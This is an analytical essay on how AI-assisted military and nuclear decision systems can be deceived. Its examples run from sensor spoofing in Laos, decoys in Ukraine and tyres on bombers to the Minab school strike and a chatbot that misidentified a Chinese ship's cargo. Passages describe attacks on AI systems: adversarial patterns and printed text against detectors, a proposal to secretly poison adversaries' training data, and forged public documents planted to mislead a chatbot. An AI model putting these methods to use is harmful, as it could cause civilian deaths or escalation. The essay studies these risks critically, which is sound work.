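The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control the decision to use them. Russia joined neither statement. Outsiders have no obvious way to verify such promises, because they may not be able to see all the software that contributes to a warning, such as a program that filters radar signals.

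Having a person in the chain also provides less protection than one might expect. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that SAC crews in 1980 could see direct sensor data showing no attack, but still gave weight to a display of random numbers. If an AI program had produced a detailed assessment instead, calling NORAD might not have settled the matter, because the staff there might not have known how the program reached its assessment.

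*Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) focuses more on systems outside nuclear command. An adversary might alter drone images to hide a mobile missile launcher, or compromise surveillance software that supplies information to nuclear commanders. The commanders could then see a threat that did not exist, even if their own systems contained no AI. Saltini recommends keeping AI out of critical nuclear functions and being able to return to manual control. Saltini argues that such attacks could happen but does not estimate how likely they are.

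*Adversarial artificial intelligence*, which RAND Europe published for the British Foreign Office on 29 September 2026, examines how attacks on military AI could affect strategic stability. It covers their effects on credibility, escalation, trust and attribution (establishing who was responsible). It argues that earlier research has focused on the benefits of working AI systems and paid little attention to what happens when someone disrupts them.

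The American alarms suggest that it would be especially difficult to determine who or what caused a false warning. Investigators could not reproduce the 1979 failure, and the chip suspected in 1980 worked normally when they tested it. If a rival had planted the false data, the crews would not have known during the alarm, and the government might not have known weeks later. Blaming a rival for a broken chip could be just as dangerous as failing to detect sabotage.

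### More time or less

AI could give leaders more time to decide. If it cut the analysis of a satellite warning from six minutes to one, people would have five more minutes. It might also detect preparations for an attack hours before a launch, or contradictions that tired officers miss. On 3 June 1980, a program that compared the command posts' displays could have found within a second that they disagreed. That comparison does not need AI, though, and NORAD's repairs used ordinary software.

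AI can help people understand a satellite warning sooner, but they would still have to wait for the radar check. A ground radar detects a missile only after it has risen above the horizon, so the 10 to 15 minutes between the satellite and radar warnings of a land-based missile are mostly flight time.

AI in warning systems could also leave leaders with less time, because commanders might use the minutes it saves to act earlier instead of checking longer. A government that believed a rival's AI could find its mobile missiles might feel pressure to launch them before losing them. Warning models would have to be trained on simulations and test launches, since there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack, and neural networks can produce high-confidence outputs for data unlike anything in their training. Petrov already distrusted his satellites, but an officer whose AI system had been right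 for ten years would find it harder to doubt, because people tend to accept the output of a machine they trust.

Much of the time pressure comes from policy rather than technology. A country that plans to launch its missiles before they can be destroyed has to decide while the incoming missiles are still in flight. One that relies on forces able to survive an attack, such as submarines at sea, can wait for explosions to confirm the warning. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, argued that the United States weakened its safeguards in the late 1970s when it made launching under attack part of its war plans. A government that kept that option would still have to decide before the first explosion, even if AI saved it five minutes. Giving up the option would gain far more time, but the government would have to accept that it might lose its land-based missiles.

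## Decoys and false signals against automated targeting

The false missile warnings of 1979 to 1983 were accidental, but a commander who picks targets from sensor data has to expect deliberate false signals, because the enemy often controls the ground that the sensors cover. The United States faced this problem in Laos between 1967 and 1972, when it used computers and hidden sensors to find trucks. Armies now search for targets with drones and image-recognition software, and their opponents use wooden guns and inflatable launchers as decoys.

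### From a sensor in the jungle to a bomb

Igloo White was a US sensor network along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the roads and paths through southern Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, the supply trucks used darkness, jungle and bad weather as cover, and the United States could not send large numbers of ground troops into neutral Laos to stop them.

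Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings along known roads. Acoustic sensors hung in the trees by their parachutes and picked up engines and voices. Seismic sensors sank into the ground and detected vibration. The sensors' signals were too weak to reach the control centre in Thailand, so an aircraft circling overhead relayed them. Two IBM computers at the centre stored maps of the trail and the position of every sensor.

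When a convoy set off one sensor after another, analysts could work out its direction and speed. A convoy that took three minutes to cover the kilometre between two sensors was moving at 20 km/h, so five minutes later it would be about 1.7 km further on if it stayed on the road at that speed. Strike aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). Under a method called Commando Bolt, crews bombed coordinates computed from the sensor signals, at night and often without seeing a truck.

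### False signals on the trail

Many false signals had no human cause. Wind, thunder, rain and frogs set off the seismic sensors. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, adds that a device for detecting truck ignitions also responded to lightning. An officer at the centre recalled that, because of radio interference, voices on a tape might belong to North Vietnamese soldiers, airmen at a US base in Thailand or the Saigon police.

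The North Vietnamese added false signals of their own. One of their generals said his side could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle and the object seemed to fall more slowly. Troops who knew roughly where a sensor had landed could destroy it, avoid it or deceive it, "perhaps" with a recording of truck noises, Nalty writes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in trees to mislead chemical sensors meant to detect people. An enthusiasts' website, The Ho Chi Minh Trail, repeats stories that they moved sensors or drove trucks in circles around them to imitate a large convoy, but calls the stories unverified.

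Operators at the US centre could partly check a seismic alarm by switching on a microphone in the same area and listening for engines. This could rule out a tape recorder, which would not shake the ground like a truck, or a herd of animals, which would not sound like one. Real trucks driving in circles would have passed both tests. Moving a sensor would also have defeated the check, because the computer would have placed genuine trucks on the wrong stretch of road. Even without enemy interference, sensors often landed some distance from their recorded positions. In 1972 a strike meant for the generator at a suspected missile site destroyed a sensor instead.

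Writers disagree about how much the deception achieved. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) calls the project mildly successful at best and "easily spoofed", but gives no figures. Nalty is more cautious about the recordings. Nobody seems to have counted how many false convoys the centre tracked or how many bombs they drew.

The evidence that hiding worked is much better. Sensors could monitor only the roads that the Americans had already found, and North Vietnamese crews built one or two miles of new road a day. In 1972 tanks reached South Vietnam after travelling the whole trail undetected. By the following January, trucks could drive the length of the trail under cover except where they crossed streams. The North Vietnamese probably gained more by staying out of the sensors' range than they did by trying to deceive them.

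### Claimed and estimated truck losses

The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged more trucks with each dry season. Staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported in 1971 that most officials discounted these claims by about 30%. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency used a formula that cut pilots' claims by 75%. The table applies both discounts to every season.

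| Dry season | Claimed destroyed or damaged | With a 30% discount | With a 75% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

Both discounts were rules of thumb, and physical evidence was scarce. Early in the 1969–70 season, reconnaissance aircraft photographed roads at dawn to look for wrecks and confirmed only 7 of 103 reported kills, but the Air Force did not lower its totals. The true share may have been higher, because crews sometimes reported the wrong coordinates and bad weather gave the North Vietnamese time to drag wrecks into the jungle.

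The Air Force historian Eduard Mark partly defends the claims, having found that the number of trucks the Air Force said it destroyed roughly matched the number North Vietnam imported. His defence is hard to accept for the 1970–71 season. According to Nalty, North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, or under 18,000 in all, and the Air Force claimed more than 19,000 destroyed or damaged in that season alone. Crews may have damaged the same truck several times, which would explain part of the excess.

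The published totals also do not separate trucks found by sensors from those that aircraft found without them. General Alton Slay, who ran operations for the Air Force command in Vietnam, doubted that anyone could prove Commando Bolt had destroyed a single truck. Crews often saw only the flash of their own bombs in the dark, so a strike on a tape recorder would have looked much the same as a strike on a convoy.

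The errors then spread into estimates of the enemy's strength. In the first season, analysts subtracted 2.09 tons of supplies for each truck they counted as destroyed, so 1,000 mistaken kills would have lowered their estimate by 2,090 tons without any actual loss of supplies. The CIA looked instead at whether North Vietnamese forces in the South could still fight when they chose, and concluded that the bombing at most inconvenienced them. False truck reports could not distort that measure, although shortages could have causes other than the bombing.

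### Decoys in Ukraine

In Ukraine, drones have largely taken over the search for targets, and both sides build decoys to deceive them. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had made wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Russian drones spotted the copies and passed their positions to warships in the Black Sea. A senior Ukrainian official told the newspaper that the copies had drawn at least ten cruise missiles in a few weeks.

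Photographs showed that the decoys existed, but the figure for the number of missiles came from one side in the war. Russia's claims give it some indirect support. A US diplomat said that by that August Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. Outside analysts did not confirm a destroyed launcher from video until March 2024. Some of the claimed hits were presumably on decoys, and others may have been misses or inventions, as with the trucks in Laos.

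Volunteer workshops make cheaper copies. The BBC reported in 2025 that a plywood M777 howitzer cost $500 to $600 to make, while the Lancet attack drones that Russia typically used against it cost about $35,000 each. At those prices, a $600 copy pays for itself if it has a 2% chance of drawing a Lancet strike. This calculation excludes the labour and danger of setting up the copy near the front.

Russia sends decoy drones alongside its armed Shahed drones. One decoy, the Gerbera, is a cheap drone made largely of foam and plywood that resembles a Shahed. Some decoys carry a reflector that makes them look larger on radar. In 2024 the Associated Press, citing a person familiar with the production and a Ukrainian electronics specialist, reported that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was sending.

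Evidence has since come from Poland, which is not fighting in the war. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered its airspace, and NATO fighters shot some down with missiles that cost many times as much as a Gerbera. Much of the wreckage Polish authorities recovered came from Gerberas.

In all these reports, people seem to have chosen the targets, so the cases show that decoys work on people but not that they fool software. Software might detect that a wooden launcher gives off no engine heat. Some manufacturers already add heaters and radar reflectors to their decoys for that reason, and a second kind of sensor helps little against a decoy that imitates both heat and radar signals.

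### Patterns and altered surroundings

An image detector scores each candidate object in a picture and reports those above a threshold. It learns to score from examples, and it may rely on features a person would consider unimportant, such as a clean outline from above or the runway around an aircraft. An opponent can therefore lower an object's score without hiding it, by covering it with a pattern or changing what surrounds it. The same approach can raise the score of something harmless.

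In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres laid across the wings of bombers at Russian air bases, probably to confuse automated targeting. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that the tyres made it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. A person would still recognise the bomber at once. Moore gave no success rate, and the tyres may also have been meant to protect against drones.

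Paul Scharre describes an informal American test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days training a detector on Marines walking around in front of it, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system was experimental and the Marines knew exactly where it was, but they didn't need to know anything about its software.

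Raising a detector's threshold helps it reject decoys but makes real targets easier to hide. Suppose an area contains 20 guns and 60 decoys. A detector that accepts 90% of the guns and half of the decoys reports 18 guns and 30 decoys, so most of its reported targets are false. With a higher threshold, it might accept 60% of the guns and 10% of the decoys, reporting 12 guns and 6 decoys but missing 8 guns instead of 2.

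Burbano and colleagues, who tested misleading signs on driving models in 2025, also tried printed text on a research system that tracks vehicles from the air. They reported success rates of up to 95.5%. As in the driving tests, the attacker could try out texts in advance, which an army facing an unfamiliar drone could not easily do.

Attacks that work in the laboratory can also be much less effective in the field, as Wang and colleagues found when they tried published sticker attacks on commercial cars. The same may be true of attacks on military detectors. No public test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured such an attack on a targeting system in service, so 95.5% is not a sound estimate for such a system.

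### When the sensor discards the evidence

People are rarely fooled by the patterns that mislead software, so having someone look at the image is an obvious protection, but the philosopher David Danks points out in IEEE Spectrum that the image may no longer exist. To save processing and memory, some systems do part of the analysis on the sensor and pass on only what the software flags as unusual, so a later reviewer may have no original image to compare with the report. Danks adds that even if the image survives, there may be no time to look at it.

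His examples of attacks date from 2015 to 2018, but the storage problem does not depend on them and is older than image recognition. In 1972 the US Air Force modified some of its microphones in Laos to find the diesel generators that powered missile radars. Each microphone filtered out everything except a 75-hertz hum and listened for seven minutes before reporting, to avoid mistaking an idling truck for a generator.

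The filter also removed what operators needed to check the sensor. If they heard nothing, they could not tell whether there was no generator or the microphone was broken. They had a large gunship fly over the area so they could listen for its engines, but still heard nothing. In about five weeks, the sensors near one village reported 91 signals. Aircraft attacked three times, but no one confirmed that a missile site had been destroyed.

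Over a radio link that carries one million bits a second, a one-megabyte image takes eight seconds to send, while a 100-byte alert takes less than a thousandth of a second. A drone could send the alert first and then a small cut-out of the image. A person could then check the target if the decision deadline is more than a few seconds away and the enemy is not jamming the link.

### Poisoned training data as a weapon

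Unlike a decoy, which has to be in place when a sensor passes, poisoned training data would corrupt the opponent's model months or years earlier, while the opponent was still building it. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), by the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti, proposes that the United States secretly poison its adversaries' training data so that their systems misidentify American equipment or misread the battlefield. The president would have to authorise the operation and notify Congress. Conti thinks using a recruited insider would be the method most likely to succeed, but also the hardest and riskiest.

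Conti also sets out several difficulties. Adversaries check where their data come from and look for anomalies. Conti warns against claiming that even a successful operation would "ensure" mistakes, because it would only make them more likely. The attacker might never learn whether the planted examples stayed in the data or whether later training removed their effect.

The legal problem is harder. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military from civilian targets and forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive. Conti does not consider these rules binding on covert action in peacetime but would follow them as policy. He would do so partly by designing the planted fault to appear only in clearly defined military situations, which requires extensive control over a system the attacker does not operate. A model that has learned to overlook American vehicles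 might fire on a civilian one instead. The adversary could keep using the faulty system and blame the United States for the deaths.

The United States would also be exposed to retaliation, because its military and related programs use open-source, commercial and foreign data. Conti argues that adversaries are developing such attacks anyway, so American restraint would not remove the threat.

The post cites no real case of one state poisoning another's targeting system, and there seems to be no publicly confirmed one. A successful operation would probably stay secret, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

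### Whether AI creates a new kind of vulnerability

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, published in March 2026, argues that the vulnerabilities military AI creates are the same in kind as existing cyber risks but have different consequences, because once commanders depend on AI to see, decide and act, interference with its data, models or computers can disrupt all three. The study draws on interviews, a workshop and invented scenarios, so this is expert judgement rather than measurement.

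The older examples support the first half of the argument. A recording of truck noise and a wooden rocket launcher both work because the sensor cannot distinguish a copy from the original, whether a person or a program interprets the signal. Even data poisoning resembles an old tactic, sabotaging equipment before the enemy receives it.

Covering bombers with tyres is harder to describe as an old form of deception. Danks considers the objection that intelligence has always been open to deception, and replies that AI allows different types because it makes errors no person would make. No intelligence officer would mistake a turtle for a rifle, as one image classifier did. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new kind of deception. As the Atlantic Council says, the attacker still tampers with data, software or hardware. But a commander can guess what would fool another officer and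 can't do the same for a detector, so the only way to find a detector's weaknesses is to test it.

The claim about larger consequences is plausible but has little direct evidence. In Laos, a false convoy led US forces to waste bombs on one stretch of road. If a thousand drones carried the same detector, a pattern that fooled one might fool them all, much as one fake headline made hundreds of simulated trading agents sell at once. Current US targeting software also combines many more feeds than Igloo White did. But in the best-documented deceptions in Ukraine, the other side wasted expensive missiles with no sign that AI was involved.

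Stronger evidence supports the study's warning that interference will be hard to distinguish from malfunction. Operators in Laos had to distinguish enemy tricks from false signals caused by frogs, lightning and misplaced sensors. Investigators traced the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 to test data and a faulty chip, but only after the alarms were over.

The Atlantic Council also calls people the most vulnerable part of these systems, because they fall for phishing, have biases and may lose skills they no longer practise, whereas Danks treats them as the safeguard. Both can be right, since an officer who would recognise a tyre-covered bomber in a photograph may still accept the software's label when reviewing hundreds of other images.

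The study recommends rehearsing backup ways to pass on information and using more varied sources of early warning, both of which would make deception harder. It acknowledges that shielding and hardening a drone add cost and weight and shorten its flight time. Armies that buy drones by the thousand because they are cheap have a strong reason to leave such protection out.

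## US military decision support in the 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Their planners used the Maven Smart System, which combines military data from many sources and helps staff choose targets. One of that day's strikes destroyed a school, apparently because planners relied on a record that was years out of date. Later that spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. No public evidence links an adversary to either error, so the data seem to have been corrupted rather than manipulated.

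### What Maven collects, ranks and passes on

Maven is a decision support system, meaning software that gathers and ranks information and recommends actions while a person makes the formal decision. It grew out of a Pentagon project, started in 2017, to find objects in drone video. The data company Palantir makes the current version. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) explain how such systems work, using Maven as their main example.

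The software takes in sensor reports, images, intelligence reports, weather data and the positions of friendly units. Such systems can also read social media, other online material and data bought from companies. They link everything in one constantly updated data store and produce different results for different users. An artillery officer might see a list of likely threats, the order in which to attack them and the units best placed to do so. Once a commander has decided, the software can write the order in the correct format and send it.

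A proposed target traditionally passes through intelligence analysts, image specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, a sequence the military calls the kill chain. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), an investigation by Bloomberg, places Maven between the first intelligence inputs and later reviews. Later reviewers may therefore all be looking at the same processed data.

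The ranking also depends on each site's existing label. If a database lists a building as a naval headquarters, the software can rank it sensibly among other naval headquarters without confirming that it still is one.

Maven had about 20,000 active users by 2025. By early 2026 all US combatant commands, the large headquarters that run military operations, had licences for it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. This spares staff from copying data between programs, but it may also remove a protection, because people who use several programs can notice when two of them show conflicting data, as the command posts' displays did in June 1980.

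### Where the claims about speed come from

The figures reported for Maven's speed measure different things. Two of them come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026).

| Claim | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people do work that took 2,000 | The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in 2022, compared with the Iraq war in 2003; Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco | Staff needed for targeting |
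| More than 179 data feeds | Manson | Sources that flow into Maven |
| From 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day | Manson | Targets the system can process, not targets struck |
| From hours to several minutes | People involved in the Pentagon's internal review; Los Angeles Times | Much of the work of preparing target lists |

None of these figures shows how many targets were correct. The number of feeds is a poor measure of corroboration because most of the 179 presumably don't indicate whether a particular building is a school, and several may repeat the same database entry. The Los Angeles Times puts the count at more than 150 inputs.

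Manson says large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, account for the rise to 5,000 targets. The models in use may have changed since then. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was about to stop using Anthropic's models for classified work.

The time available to review each item depends on the staff as well as the volume:

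time per item = number of reviewers × length of shift / number of items

The military has not published how many people review Maven's output, so suppose 20 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift a day and share the items equally.

| Items a day | Time for each with 20 reviewers | Time for each with 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 minutes 24 seconds | 72 minutes |
| 5,000 | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 14 minutes 24 seconds |

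A reviewer could read a summary and look at one image in under three minutes, but could hardly compare images from several years or search for other records of the site. Reviewers could spend longer on each item if they examined only the 1,000 that the software ranks highest, but then nobody would examine the items it ranks lower.

If a proper check took 15 minutes, checking all 5,000 items would require about 104 people on 12-hour shifts. That is five times the assumed staff, but about a twentieth of the 2,000 people who did the same kind of work as the corps in 2003. The army could use some of the labour it has saved to do these checks.

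### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported that officials intended to withhold them until after the US elections in November. Most of what is known about the internal process therefore comes from anonymous officials. United Nations investigators found in a September report that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

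Satellite images show the site's history fairly clearly. The table combines the Los Angeles Times account with Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which summarises a July 2026 CNN investigation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The school and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard are part of one compound |
| 2016 to 2017 | A fence, walls and separate entrances divide the school from the base |
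| 2018 | Images show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | A US intelligence analyst notes changes at the site |
| February 2026 | The US target record still lists the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility |

The record planners used therefore gave the building's correct location but misidentified what it was. The New York Times traced the error to the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), citing that report, officers at US Central Command (Centcom, the headquarters for the Middle East) created the coordinates from the agency's outdated data.

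The analyst entered the 2019 note in a system that was not connected to the main target database, so the note never reached the people who built the target list. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that the military reviewed the building again in later years but did not update the database.

The analysts' priorities help explain why nobody caught the error before the war. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that CNN found much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left many fixed sites unverified. This order makes sense if the main worry is that a target will move, but it does not help detect when a fixed building's use has changed.

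### Warnings that commanders set aside

CNN's sources also said the Pentagon's software had marked some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

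A mark on an old target record means only that nobody has checked the record recently, and most old records of fixed bases are probably still right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 of 1,000 targets carry the mark and four of those 400 records are wrong. A commander who ignored the marks would be right in 99% of those cases, which makes the marks easy to dismiss. But if each check took 15 minutes, 20 people could recheck all 400 records in five hours, though checks that needed new satellite images would take longer. As with a car that brakes for an unlikely pedestrian, a rare error can be bad enough to justify many unnecessary checks.

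Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian harm teams, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. According to officials involved in the Pentagon investigation, nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site, partly because planners had decided not to involve the team. The officials could not say whether a review would have exposed the error, but it would have included mapping the civilian surroundings, and the school operated openly.

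### Whether AI played a part

People had classified the Minab school site as military years before the strike, and no published evidence shows that AI chose it independently. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point about the available reporting. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) covers the early dispute in March, when lawmakers asked whether AI had picked the school and former officials blamed people instead.

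The later accounts suggest that AI had a smaller role, contributing to the failure to catch the error. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. According to the officials, some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain this expectation. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

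The officials and the company could both be right, because a program can work as its maker intended while its users believe it does more than it does. Each side also has a reason to favor its own account, since officials may prefer to put some of the blame on the software and Palantir sells it.

The two news investigations are harder to reconcile. CNN's sources describe commanders who overrode warnings, while Bloomberg's describe staff who trusted the software to warn them. The sources may be describing different people or different records. The accounts published so far do not establish whether the school's own record carried a warning. If it did, the main failure was the decision to ignore it, but if it did not, misplaced trust in Maven matters more.

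### The chatbot and the cargo ship

According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN reported the second incident on 18 September 2026, citing four anonymous sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives the most detailed summary of CNN's account.

An analyst used a chatbot to examine information from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components linked to nuclear weapons.

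The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Officials treated the report like any other and began to plan an interception. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and there were also reports of military aircraft in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the operation. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

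CNN could not determine what the cargo was. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* adds that CNN did not know whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product, and that neither the Pentagon nor the Hawaii command responded to questions. The published accounts do not include the analyst's exact question or explain why officials took a second look. It is not clear whether the public or the secret data were wrong, or whether the chatbot misread correct data.

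One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". A boarding would not necessarily have led to fighting, but armed Americans searching a Chinese ship for nuclear components that were not there would have been a serious incident during another war.

### How the report format hid the source

A chat window shows the question that prompted an answer and often a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. The analyst's second use of AI removed these signs of the answer's origin by putting it in the format of an intelligence report. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), military officials trust reports in that format. Readers would normally assume that an analyst had weighed the sources and reached the conclusion.

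Suppose such reports are right 90% of the time and a chatbot's conclusions about cargo only 60%. An officer who will order a boarding only when at least 80% sure would act on a report but check a conclusion from the chatbot. If the chatbot's conclusion is rewritten in the same format as the reports, with no mention of the chatbot, the officer will treat it as 90% reliable and may order the boarding without checking, even though the rewriting added no evidence.

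The NORAD test messages behind the false alarms of June 1980 were also formatted like real warnings. In both cases, the format led readers to trust the message more than its content justified.

Rewriting can also remove caveats. If the chatbot had called its conclusion tentative, the second step might have left that out, although nobody has published the two versions. Any reader could have checked the claim if the report had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo and had quoted the original lines of the manifest. The officials who eventually looked closely found the error in time to stop the operation, so the necessary evidence was probably available from the start.

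### Mixing open and secret sources

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that adversaries will increasingly attack the data behind military decisions. Decision support systems generally work better with more data, so armed forces have reason to combine secret intelligence with commercial and public sources, but this also leaves the systems more exposed. The article cites a Chinese ship as an example of the risk. It also warns that an attacker who means only to fool a targeting system could cause civilian deaths or escalation.

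No attack is known to have taken place, but the ship example shows how one might work. An adversary may be unable to alter secret intercepts but can often alter public information, for example by posting a forged cargo document. Suppose genuine intercepts show that a ship is heading for Iran, and the forged document lists centrifuge parts. A chatbot that reads both could report that the ship is taking nuclear components to Iran. Because the report drew partly on secret intelligence, readers might assume that this intelligence supported the claim about the cargo, when the claim would rest entirely on the forged document.

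A third party that wanted the United States and China to clash could also easily plant the document. Mixing sources is therefore most dangerous when the final report does not show which source supports each statement.

Keeping public sources out would create the opposite problem. According to The Straits Times' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, a Reuters report, the school had its own website and commercial satellite images showed its playground. These public sources were right where the military's database was wrong. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who studied ammunition supply and the planning of air missions, found that the main obstacle to better systems was access to data, much of which sits in slides and spreadsheets held by individual units. The note about the school was similarly hard to access, and connecting the two systems might have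 saved the school.

If an army checks its targets against public sources, an opponent could protect a missile store by creating a website for a fake school at the same location. One answer is to let public sources delay a strike but never justify one. The fake school would then delay the strike until new images or another independent source settled the matter. A forged cargo document could prompt an investigation but could not by itself justify sending soldiers onto a ship. The rule would also have delayed the strike on Minab. Its drawback is that an enemy could gain time for every site it was willing to disguise, much as it can with decoys.

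### Experiments on automation bias

The US military relies on people to catch such errors, since a commander makes the final decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens this protection. Manson describes an army targeting specialist who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target.

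It is easy to understand why a reviewer might accept every suggestion without checking it. If 1% of suggestions are wrong, a reviewer who handles 250 in a shift will see two or three errors on average, and one who accepts them all will be right 99% of the time. Checking each suggestion takes effort and almost always confirms it, and the reviewer may never hear about the mistakes.

Few published experiments test serving military staff on tasks like these, so most of the evidence comes from other groups. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, but this levelled off among those who knew most. The participants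 were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results may not hold for soldiers. If they do, a short introduction to a system like Maven could make overreliance worse.

In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked volunteers to decide from memory whether people in briefly displayed images were enemies or civilians. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, the volunteers changed their answer in more than half of the cases. This lowers the accuracy of anyone who starts out better than chance. Someone who is right 70% of the time and gives way in 60% of disagreements will end up right in only 46% of those disagreements. The volunteers were not soldiers, and they could not look at the image again, whereas a targeting officer usually could.

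Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers and found that they trusted an AI recommendation when it matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendation made no detectable difference. The officers did not simply follow the AI, which is reassuring when it is wrong and they have good reason to think so. But at Minab, the false label fitted what a planner would expect to find next to a Revolutionary Guard base, so an officer who behaved like the Dutch police would have accepted it.

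In a flight simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1998), airline pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered supporting signs that the simulator had never displayed. A commander's later statement that the evidence looked convincing is therefore weak proof that anyone checked it.

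Two of the best-known military cases come from combat in Iraq and Gaza. In the Iraq war of 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had classified the British plane as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had seconds to decide whether to trust that classification. In Gaza, anonymous Israeli officers told the magazine +972 in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender marked as a suspected militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account. If the officers' description is accurate, each review took about a ninth of the time available per item in the hypothetical case of 20 reviewers and 5,000 items.

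The target record for Minab consistently described a military site, so a planner could have studied it for an hour without finding the error. Opening a recent satellite image might have exposed the error in a few minutes.

### The case for faster systems

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can do in seconds work that took hours or even days, and that people will always decide what to shoot. An armed force that acts first can destroy missiles before the enemy fires them. Planners of the attack on Iran wanted to paralyse its military before it could respond, and slower preparation might have led to American or allied deaths.

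Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that older methods are slow. The standard cycle for planning air missions takes 72 hours, by which time a mobile launcher may be far away. They also make the general argument that software can process more information than people, find patterns they miss and work without getting tired. They acknowledge that new uses bring new risks. Some of their examples are of systems that do not exist yet.

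They also point out that large staffs and careful procedures have never prevented all errors. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases they used to check the target did not show the embassy's new location. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. The close resemblance to the later error at Minab weakens the claim that AI was a necessary cause of that error.

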